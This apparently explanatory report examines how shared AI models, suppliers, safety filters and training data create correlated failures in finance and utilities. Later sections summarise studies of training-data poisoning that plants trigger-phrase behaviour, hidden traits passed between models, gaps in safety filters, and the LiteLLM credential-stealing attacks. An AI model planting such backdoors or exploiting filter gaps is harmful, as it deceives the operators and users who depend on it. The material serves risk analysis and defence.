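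Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions for the two leaderboards. On Helm, they cannot tell whether the models are independent or all too alike for the analysis to reveal what they share. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. Goel and colleagues had found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explains why overlap rises with accuracy. Both findings can be right, because Goel and colleagues address that rise, while Jo and colleagues address the overall level of overlap.

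For an operator, the dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk, because two models fail together just as often whatever the reason. If they fail because the inputs are hard, a third developer's model will probably fail too, and the operator should get better data or send those cases to a person. If the models share a defect, a model without it would help. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to test a varied set of models and questions, to decide from theory which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, and to report results under several reasonable baselines.

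*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of mistakes. Some come from random choices in training, and retraining on the same data can produce a model that avoids them. Others come from gaps in the data, and only more data will help. If one record in 10,000 shows a rare fault, a random sample of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no examples, and every model trained on that sample may miss the fault. With 50,000 records, the chance falls below 1%.

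### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a limit on the accuracy of combined models that holds whatever causes them to fail together. Let β be the fraction of questions on which every model is wrong. (This is not the beta factor that reliability engineers use.) A system that always returns one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, because no model gives the right answer on the rest. The limit applies to majority votes and to routers, which choose a model for each question, but not to a system that can stop and ask a person.

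Chen acknowledges that the limit predates language models, but adds a proof that β cannot be determined from the correlation between pairs of models, which is what researchers usually report. A small example shows why. Three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions in each of two cases.

| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
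| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. But β is 25% in case 1 and zero in case 2. In case 1, a majority vote gets three questions right, the most that any method of choosing among the models' answers could achieve. In case 2, a perfect router would get all four right, but a majority vote gets only one. A low β therefore means that choosing well among the models' answers could improve accuracy, but it doesn't show how to choose.

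*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

Chen's first measurement of β was much too high. In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed on 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test, which put β at 5.2%. An audit then traced all 17 failures to evaluation errors, which reduced the count to zero, according to Chen's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). The grading was defective in 16 cases. For example, one reference answer was "864 inches²", which no response could match. In the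 other case, an answer had been cut short.

A second result disappeared. Chen had reported that every model failed on 10 of 79 science questions when answering without a list of options, but most of those 10 made no sense without the options. Among 54 questions that did make sense, at least one model answered each correctly, although under the strictest marking rule every model failed on four.

A faulty answer key marks every model wrong on the same question, so the results look the same as if the models shared a blind spot. Counts of questions that every model missed therefore call for caution. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in an earlier comparison missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but someone would have to read those questions to find out how many had faulty keys.

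The corrected result is encouraging, but it gives an infrastructure operator little assurance. There was no question among the 330 that all 67 models failed, which shows with 99% confidence only that they all fail together on fewer than about 1.4% of such questions. An operator is also more likely to run two or three models than 67, and a small group will fail together more often.

Chen's data include a comparison closer to that operator's choice. On a hard multiple-choice test, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.40 if they came from the same provider and 0.38 if they did not. If each model errs on 20% of questions, a pair from one provider fails together on 10.4% of them and a pair from two providers on 10.1%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The second model is right on about half of the questions the first gets wrong, and choosing it from another provider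 barely raises that share. On an easier mix of tests the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.53 for the same provider and 0.46 for different ones. Both sets of figures predate the audit, and any grading errors in them would make the models look more alike than they are.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

The risks described so far come from models being wrong at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan identified a different problem with uniformity, which arises when people choose from a limited supply. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, each hiring one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking.

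Suppose there are three applicants, two suitable and one unsuitable. A firm's own ranking puts the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The shared algorithm is more accurate and never puts the unsuitable applicant first, but puts them second 55% of the time. Both methods order the two suitable applicants at random, and the firms' own rankings are independent of each other and of the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable applicant.

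| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 27.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 27.5% chance of a bad hire, compared with 26% if both had kept their own rankings. The chance is higher because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas with separate rankings it would make a fresh assessment of the remaining applicants.

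Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in one standard model of ranking errors, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm would attract both firms and leave them worse off than if each had used its own ranking. The loss may be small. In one of their examples the firms' total benefit falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But they also constructed cases in which sharing the algorithm turns an overall benefit into a net harm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings, both firms gain from sharing it. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

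### Testing the objections to monoculture

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later examined the broader case against algorithmic monoculture. The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, it may shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. With a single algorithm, someone who narrowly misses the first job is likely to get the next, because the winner is no longer available. An applicant whom all 90 algorithms rank second can still get no job if each employer has a different favorite.

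Kim and colleagues simulated an earlier stage of hiring, in which 20 employers each chose an AI model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% expected if each employer had picked applicants independently at random. This supports the worry about interviews, but Hedden and Raghavan answer that an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

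A common algorithm might also exclude a whole social group, but Hedden and Raghavan find that this depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using only one guarantees that a group is excluded. If no algorithm is that biased, a single algorithm cannot leave all of a group's members without jobs, but a mixture can by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the results.

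Two other objections are that a single algorithm might give a rejected applicant no way to do better elsewhere, and that it might encourage everyone to learn how to trick it. Hedden and Raghavan think neither objection is decisive. An algorithm can take account of new qualifications, and a system with many algorithms favors people who can send many applications. An algorithm that averages several scores is also harder to trick than one that relies on a single score.

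One concern about employers sharing a hiring algorithm is the loss of information. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, employers who made independent estimates hired better people than employers who shared one equally accurate estimate. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. Sharing an algorithm is therefore no worse than using different ones, provided somebody can collect the separate estimates and their errors are independent. Measurements of foundation models make that independence doubtful. If models share their errors, there is less benefit from averaging them, and also less from having each employer use a different one.

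A monoculture may stop looking for better options, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to it. If everyone relies on the same record of results, a good option that starts badly may never get another try. If one group abandons a good option this way 10% of the time, three groups with separate records and independent results would all abandon it only once in 1,000 times. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in a simple choice between two options, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better one more often than a single group that shares all its information. Many online platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some users options that look second-best.

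### From hiring to infrastructure

Hedden and Raghavan's answer about exclusion does not apply to a power grid. When an algorithm rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job, but when a faulty model cuts off one town's electricity, no other town gains a supply. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit with the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Similarly, all twelve of an electricity company's control centres can fail at once.

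Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to infrastructure only where operators draw on a shared pool, as when several utilities might use the same model to decide which repair crews to hire after a storm. It gives no reason for a water utility that treats only its own water to avoid the most accurate model.

Competition is also less likely to correct the problem in infrastructure than in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan expect some employers to leave a shared algorithm when it overlooks good applicants, because they can then hire those applicants. A water utility wins no customers by running a different model from the utility in the next city, and it may pay more for the model and the staff. If variety among utilities' models is worth having, a regulator or the utilities acting together will probably have to arrange it.

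The argument about exploration applies well here, because any number of utilities can follow the same advice at once. If they all follow a shared model's advice to replace their pumps after ten years, nobody finds out whether the pumps would have lasted fifteen. Utilities could keep using the same model and still learn this if a regulator had a few of them keep some of their less important pumps for longer and share the results.

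## Banks and utilities that depend on the same AI suppliers

An error that several AI models share does more damage when many organizations act on those models' output. The best figures on how many organizations use the same models come from finance. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the industry and its regulators between October 2025 and January 2026 for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Of all respondents, 69% relied on OpenAI, as did 76% of those in the industry, according to Seers (2026) in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Just over half used Google's models and just over a third used Anthropic's.

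Those shares add up to more than 150%, which means many respondents had more than one supplier, and at least 19% must have used both OpenAI and Google. But the figures don't measure how much each respondent depends on a supplier, because a bank that drafts emails with a model counts the same as one that approves loans with it. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that most current uses give the AI limited autonomy, though this is starting to change.

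The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, names dependence on outside suppliers as a key vulnerability and one of the hardest for regulators to monitor, because data are limited and AI systems keep changing.

### Outages and shared errors

An AI supplier can harm many users at once if its service stops or if it gives them all the same bad answer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes both possibilities.

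In the Bank's outage scenario, banks rely on outside models to serve customers, one or more of the main models stop working, and many banks cannot make urgent payments. The Bank compares this with the disruption that CrowdStrike's faulty update caused in 2024. It considers the danger greatest where users cannot switch suppliers quickly.

A contract with a second supplier may not be enough, because if a large supplier fails, its customers will all turn to their backups at once. Suppose one supplier handles half of an industry's AI work and two others handle a quarter each. If the two smaller suppliers can each take on 20% more than they do now, they can absorb only a fifth of the largest supplier's work when it stops. The rest would go undone even if every bank had a backup contract. Spare capacity may also be scarce. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the Bank for International Settlements,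 which serves central banks, reports growing shortages of electricity and advanced chips for AI.

An outage is obvious within minutes, but a bank may need years to learn that a model underestimates the risk of some kind of loan. Until then, a backup is little use because nobody knows to switch to it. In the Bank of England's second scenario, many firms use the same open-source model components or data, with an unknown error in them. They all charge too little for risky loans, and several major banks eventually take losses together and cut back their lending. The Bank sees a precedent in the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk without using modern AI.

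The remedies differ as well. A bank that runs an open-source model on its own computers can keep working when the developer's service goes down, but its copy has the same flaws as everyone else's. To catch those flaws, somebody has to compare the model's answers with what actually happens. Many firms may find this difficult, since about half of those in a 2024 survey cited by the Bank said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

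In November 2026 the ECB published its own analysis, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The ECB found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the technology for different tasks, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports. Outages are the clearest example. If one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses it to look for fraud, an outage stops both, whereas an error in judging farm loans affects only the first. The ECB also identifies a less direct exposure, since banks lend to companies that AI is changing. An outage could therefore hit a bank and its borrowers on the same day.

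The ECB paper calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' skills. BIS briefly makes similar recommendations in a chapter that focuses much more on whether the boom in AI investment will last. BIS wants supervisors to see more of how market participants use AI, so that they can detect herding and similar exposures from similar models.

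These warnings rest mostly on reasoning and scenarios. The CrowdStrike outage and the 2008 financial crisis show that both kinds of failure can happen, but neither shows how likely an AI model is to cause one. The Bank of England has started to look for better evidence. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank told a parliamentary committee it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding by trading agents. The committee had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

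### Banks that diversify in the same way

In 2011 Robert May, who had earlier studied the stability of ecosystems, examined the stability of banking systems with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. They argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had spread their holdings in much the same way. This made each bank look safer, but it also made the banks so alike that one shock could bring down many of them. They wanted regulators to consider the diversity of the whole system as well as each bank's balance sheet, and to require the biggest and best-connected banks to hold larger buffers against losses.

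The same year, Beale, Rand, Nowak, May and others published a model that defines the conflict between the bank and the system precisely. An example with two banks and two assets shows the conflict. Suppose that in a crisis each asset independently loses between 0 and 10% of its value, with every amount equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than 9% of its holdings.

If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. If a bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it fails only when the two losses average more than 9%. This happens 2% of the time, because both losses have to be near their maximum. An equal split therefore cuts the bank's own risk by four-fifths, the most that any split can. But if both banks do this, their holdings are identical, so whenever one fails, the other does too.

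| Holdings | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different asset each | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Half of each asset | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two-thirds in one asset, a different one for each bank | 2.25% | 3% | 1.5% |

The last row, in which both banks diversify but in different ways, is close to what Beale and his colleagues recommend. Each bank accepts slightly more risk than it would choose for itself, and the chance of losing both falls by a quarter. This is better for society than identical holdings if losing both banks is more than three times as bad as losing one. Complete separation is better than identical holdings only if losing both is more than 18 times as bad, so the example gives little support for avoiding diversification altogether.

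Banks could face the same choice with AI models. A bank that averages the credit scores from two models is less exposed to an error in either. But if every bank averages the same two models with the same weights, an error large enough to mislead one bank will mislead them all. Giving each bank a different main model would reduce this shared risk, though by less than the table shows if the models' errors overlap, as benchmark tests suggest they do. No bank has much reason to rely on a different main model on its own, because it would bear the extra risk and the others would share the benefit.

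### A simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for this kind of overlap in trading decisions. They divide each trader's action into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. The remainder might be a reaction to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. If *N* traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

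variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, while the second stays the same however many there are.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Averaging seven independent models would reduce it to 0.003, but with the measured correlation, averaging seven reduces it only to about 0.012. Ross and colleagues calculated that averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010.

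Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of the correlation.

The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. Even a fairly large difference would be hard to detect with three pairs. The remainder also isn't necessarily a mistake. If an analyst's view is informative, good traders should all respond to it, and better models may agree more because they read the same evidence correctly.

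In the second part of the study, the researchers put AI models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. In each run, one AI model controlled some or all of the traders, and any others bought and sold at random. The researchers measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

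The more AI traders there were, the closer the price came to the true value. When all the traders were AI, the price was off by an average of 1.3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between the price and the true value. Uniformity did no harm here because all the traders had accurate information and pushed the price toward the true value.

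Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, a trader who believed the comments would value the asset at about 90 and sell at a price of 100, when it should have bought. With only AI traders, the price was now five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were mixed and generic, all three models got the direction right every time.

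This is good evidence that identical traders with identical misinformation can be worse than traders who know nothing. It is weaker evidence about real markets, which differ from the simulation in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. Nobody in the simulation checked the false claim against another source or made money by betting against the crowd, as some real investors would. But the simulation also left out lenders, who can force investors trading with borrowed money to sell when prices fall. These sales push prices down further, and the Bank of England worries that similar AI strategies would make this worse. All three models are well behind the best now available, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

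No run mixed different AI models, so the study doesn't show whether a market with several models would have resisted the false comments. It might not have, since the comments misled every model to some degree, but the models differed enough for a mixture to be worth testing. Simulations by the ECB raise a different concern. Trading agents based on language models were less coordinated but more unpredictable than agents that learn by trial and error, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*.

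### Electricity and water

Utilities use AI to balance loads and spot unusual behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The survey figures for banks can't be applied to utilities, because utilities buy different products and often run them on their own equipment. But an electricity grid resembles a market in that its members all draw on one shared supply, so many small decisions can add up to a large disturbance.

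Suppose ten electricity companies on one grid each own a battery that can supply 100 megawatts for an hour, and all use the same model to predict when demand will peak. If the model predicts 5 p.m. and the peak comes at 6, all ten batteries will be empty at the peak and the grid will be 1,000 megawatts short. If the companies use five different models, with two companies using each, and only one model is wrong, the grid will be 200 megawatts short. A grid with 500 megawatts in reserve can cover only the smaller shortfall. Five models that are each wrong as often as the single one would cause more shortfalls, but the reserve would usually cover them.

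Water systems in different cities are seldom connected in this way. A shared model can still give them all the same bad advice, but one city's mistake doesn't make another's worse. The outage may be the more serious risk for them, and its effects depend mainly on whether staff can run the plant without the model.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, and they worry that this will leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. American nuclear regulators insisted on separate manual controls for a similar reason, but these controls are only useful to people who know how to operate the plant with them. A utility that wants to keep manual operation as an option will have to pay for staff and regular practice that seem unnecessary in most years.

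They also point out that AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telephone networks, and that the companies providing these increasingly need AI. A power failure might therefore disable a model that the electricity company needs to restore power. Backup generators and data centres in other regions reduce this risk. A grid operator can reduce it further by making sure it can restart its grid without any outside service.

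The evidence for shared dependence is strongest for cloud computing. Pendleton and his co-authors warned in January 2024 about how much depended on a handful of cloud companies, and they say several large outages have since demonstrated the risk. The warning also applies to the many AI models that run on those companies' computers, but it concerns outages rather than bad advice from the models. Larry Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that separate reviews of five sectors all found organizations adopting AI faster than they could govern it. That finding supports the general concern but doesn't measure how many organizations use the same supplier.

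Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply established practices for making technology resilient now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. The comparison is persuasive about timing, because a utility that is still choosing a model can ask for data in a format that competing products could use, while one that has built ten years of procedures around a single product may find that no competitor can replace it.

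### The case for a few large suppliers

Concentration also has advantages. A large supplier can spread the cost of strong security over many customers. The most powerful models take a great deal of capital to build, as the Bank of England notes, so having more suppliers might mean having weaker models. In Ross and colleagues' market, a shared model with accurate information improved prices.

Supervision is also easier when many banks use the same large supplier. Britain created a system in 2023 for overseeing outside companies that are critical to its financial sector, and regulators published the rules in November 2024. The Bank of England says some suppliers of AI models and data could come under it. One examination of a large supplier can then replace much of the checking that hundreds of banks would otherwise do separately, often with less access and expertise. The Bank expects small,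 specialized AI suppliers to be harder even to identify.

People in the industry seem to find this approach more attractive than diversity. OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, reports a poll from an October 2025 workshop on AI risks, in which participants could choose up to two ways to strengthen resilience against problems at suppliers. Of the participants, 52% chose new legislation for AI suppliers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and 27% chose moving to alternative suppliers. The poll covered one workshop, and participants may have preferred measures that put the work on suppliers instead of on themselves.

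Good supervision makes an outage or a serious flaw less likely, but not smaller. As in the earlier example of a hundred operators, a single supplier may have to be several times as reliable as its smaller rivals to make up for the greater size of its failures. It needs less of an advantage if the rivals tend to fail together.

Supervisors who examine only the supplier may also miss risks from how its customers use the model. For example, they could find that a model is accurate and well defended without learning that forty banks use it to decide when to sell the same bonds. They would need information from the banks as well, which is why both the ECB and BIS ask for better data on who uses AI and for what.

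## Shared safety filters, training data and connecting software

A bank or utility that buys AI models from several developers may still send every request through the same supporting software. Suppose an operator at a water plant asks an AI service how much chlorine to add after heavy rain. Connecting software converts the question into the format the model's supplier requires and attaches the utility's access key. The question then goes through a **safety filter**, a separate model or rule set that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, and a filter checks that too before the operator sees it.

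| Part of the service | What services with different main models often share |
|---|---|
| Connecting software | An open-source library |
| Input filter | An open filter or a hosted filtering service |
| Main model | Training data, and sometimes a base model |
| Output filter | An open filter or hosted service, often the same one that checks the input |

If the input filter misclassifies a question about chlorine as one about chemical weapons, the operator gets no answer, and switching to another main model won't help. Every other utility whose service uses that filter has the same problem.

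### How developers make and use safety filters

Many safety filters are language models. Developers make them by further training an existing model on thousands of requests and answers labeled safe or unsafe. The filter reads a new text and returns a label, and the service's own code then blocks the text or lets it through. Meta's Llama Guard 3 can check both requests and answers and also names the category of harm, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026).

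Developers can also train a filter on corrections of its mistakes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a team that sorted its filter's errors into types, such as failing to catch answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. The team then generated new examples of each type for further training.

Users can download open filters for free and run them on their own computers. With a hosted service, they send each text to another company to be checked. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five hosted services, one each from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, plus Perspective API from Google's technology incubator, Jigsaw. *TRACE* (2026) lists the origins of the main open filters, including these four.

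| Filter | Developer | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (larger version) | Meta | Llama 3.1 | HH-RLHF and the company's own data |
| NemotronGuard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | A set of 514,617 examples |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and the company's own data |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral | A set of 86,759 examples |

Two filters from different companies can therefore share a base model or training data. NemotronGuard has the same base model as Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma has a different one, but its developers also used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human judgements of chatbot answers. *ThinkGuard* (2025) found that Aegis Guard, a further-trained version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original.

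### How often filters are wrong, and whether they err together

*RealHarm* (2025) tested filters on problems that had occurred in real AI applications. The hosted services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Jigsaw raised few false alarms but caught only 10 to 50% of the unsafe conversations. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma had moderate detection rates but raised many more false alarms. These results are from early 2025, and newer filters may do better.

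The results also depend heavily on the subject. In one of the education tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), WildGuard caught 77% of the harmful material on average across four risk categories, Amazon's Bedrock filter caught 42% and the larger ShieldGemma caught 15%. A weak second filter adds little, even if it catches only items the first one misses. In one category, WildGuard caught 68% and Amazon's filter caught 10%, so a service that used both could catch at most 78%.

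A filter's false alarms can also affect every product that uses it. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 sometimes flagged a model's refusal as unsafe because the refusal named the harmful topic. That error does little damage, since the user gets no help either way. It would matter much more to a water plant if a filter wrongly flagged a useful answer about chlorine.

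Published studies report more on how often filters agree than on how often they make the same mistakes. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that three filters and classifiers each gave the same verdict as a fourth, Qwen3Guard, on 85 to 91% of 467 answers to harmful requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counted only agreement above chance, as Goel and colleagues did for main models. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66 out of 1 as a pair, and the two pairs that included ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48.

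These figures don't show how often the filters make the same errors. If two filters disagree on 100 of 1,000 texts, exactly one is wrong on each of those 100, but both could be wrong on none of the other 900 or on hundreds. There is some evidence that errors differ. *CorrectGuard* (2026) built tools to predict when a filter is wrong, and trained a separate one for each of three open filters because the filters were right and wrong on different inputs. Still, an input that wrongly gets past one filter may also get past others.

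Filters from different companies can have the same gap. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that Google's ShieldGemma flagged no more than 6% of misinformation prompts in any of eight languages, about as few as Meta's first Llama Guard. Both companies had used the HH-RLHF dataset for these filters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also used it for Llama Guard 3, which did considerably better. Misinformation may have been outside what the two weaker filters were meant to catch.

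### Shared and corrupted training data

Developers train their main models on large amounts of public web text, and many start from the same collections, such as Common Crawl's free archive of web pages. They also reuse smaller datasets, and increasingly they have existing models write, select and label the training text. For example, Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers, was generated with an OpenAI model. A mistake in one of these shared sources can reach models from many companies.

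An attacker could also corrupt the training data on purpose. Researchers had usually assumed that this would require controlling some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). It found that the number of corrupted documents needed was small and nearly the same for every model size in the experiments. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

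Adding more clean text to a shared collection may therefore give little protection, and large and small models trained on it could pick up the same hidden behavior. But the study tested simple behaviors, such as producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect. The researchers put the corrupted documents into the training data themselves, so the study doesn't show how many would remain after different developers cleaned the same web pages.

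### Traits that pass between models

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that contains only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student often came to prefer owls too.

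Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can pass a hidden trait to a student through training data only if the two share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that this is because the trait affects the numbers the teacher generates partly through internal features specific to that base model. This matters to anyone who buys several models for safety, because two companies may sell products adapted from one open base model. If both companies train on text from a teacher with that base, both products could acquire its hidden trait. A product with a different base model would have some protection.

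Later work shows that the protection is incomplete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They looked for students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. The comparison students had not learned from a biased teacher.

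| Teacher and student | Share of runs with such a student | Typical increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is measured as the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. It was usually tiny between different models, but in one run with different starting weights and data order it reached 61 points. Using a different base model therefore makes this kind of influence much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

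Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is fragile and depends on LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They also found that the effect usually disappeared if the student's opening instructions changed after training. Feng and colleagues agree that the training method makes a large difference. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. With far more data, however, full retraining could also transfer the preference. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect without LoRA.

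The stronger claim, that the effect is only an artifact of LoRA, therefore looks wrong. Small companies that adapt open models are probably the most exposed, since they have the most reason to save money by using LoRA. But the traits in these experiments were mostly harmless preferences, and nobody has shown that a tendency to misread sensor data would spread the same way. Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem. If a leading model's explanation of a pump fault is wrong, any model trained on that explanation can learn the mistake, whatever its base model.

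### Two attacks through LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library and server program that lets software use more than 100 AI models through one interface. It makes using a variety of models easier because customers can switch between them without rewriting much code. But it also puts one program between the customer and all those models, and that program often holds the access keys for each of them.

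On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the developers had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so their system ran a compromised one. The attackers stole the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, which were in the same environment as the scanner.

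PyPI, the public index that distributes LiteLLM, counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions (*Incident Report*, 2026). PyPI says they were available for two hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes. The longer figure fits the downloads better. Programmers and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if all of them were malicious versions.

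PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. Those that specified an older version were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers running the official packaged server were also unaffected because it fixed the version of each component. But some organizations could have received the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because another product they used, such as a framework for building AI agents, included it. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected 2,500 organizations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is a reconstruction and still needs independent checking.

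Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces a second attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never canceled the key itself. An attacker used it to obtain a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The token gave the attacker control over all of the company's code, and on October 21 the attacker released another version that stole credentials. After March, the developers had separated the steps of their release process and begun to replace long-lived publishing credentials, but those changes could not stop someone with the owner's permissions.

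Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that users downloaded this version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release. No affected organization has publicly confirmed a breach.

An electricity company that used models from four developers through LiteLLM could have lost the keys to all four at once. Adding a second connecting library would have kept the company running if LiteLLM stopped, but if both libraries held all the keys, a thief would have had two ways to get them, as in the earlier example of operators that hold copies of the same secret.

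### The case for sharing

A small developer working alone could rarely build a filter as good as a shared one. If labeling a text takes one minute, labeling as many examples as WildGuard's developers used would take about 1,450 hours, most of a working year. A small developer can instead download WildGuard for free and read published evidence about where it fails.

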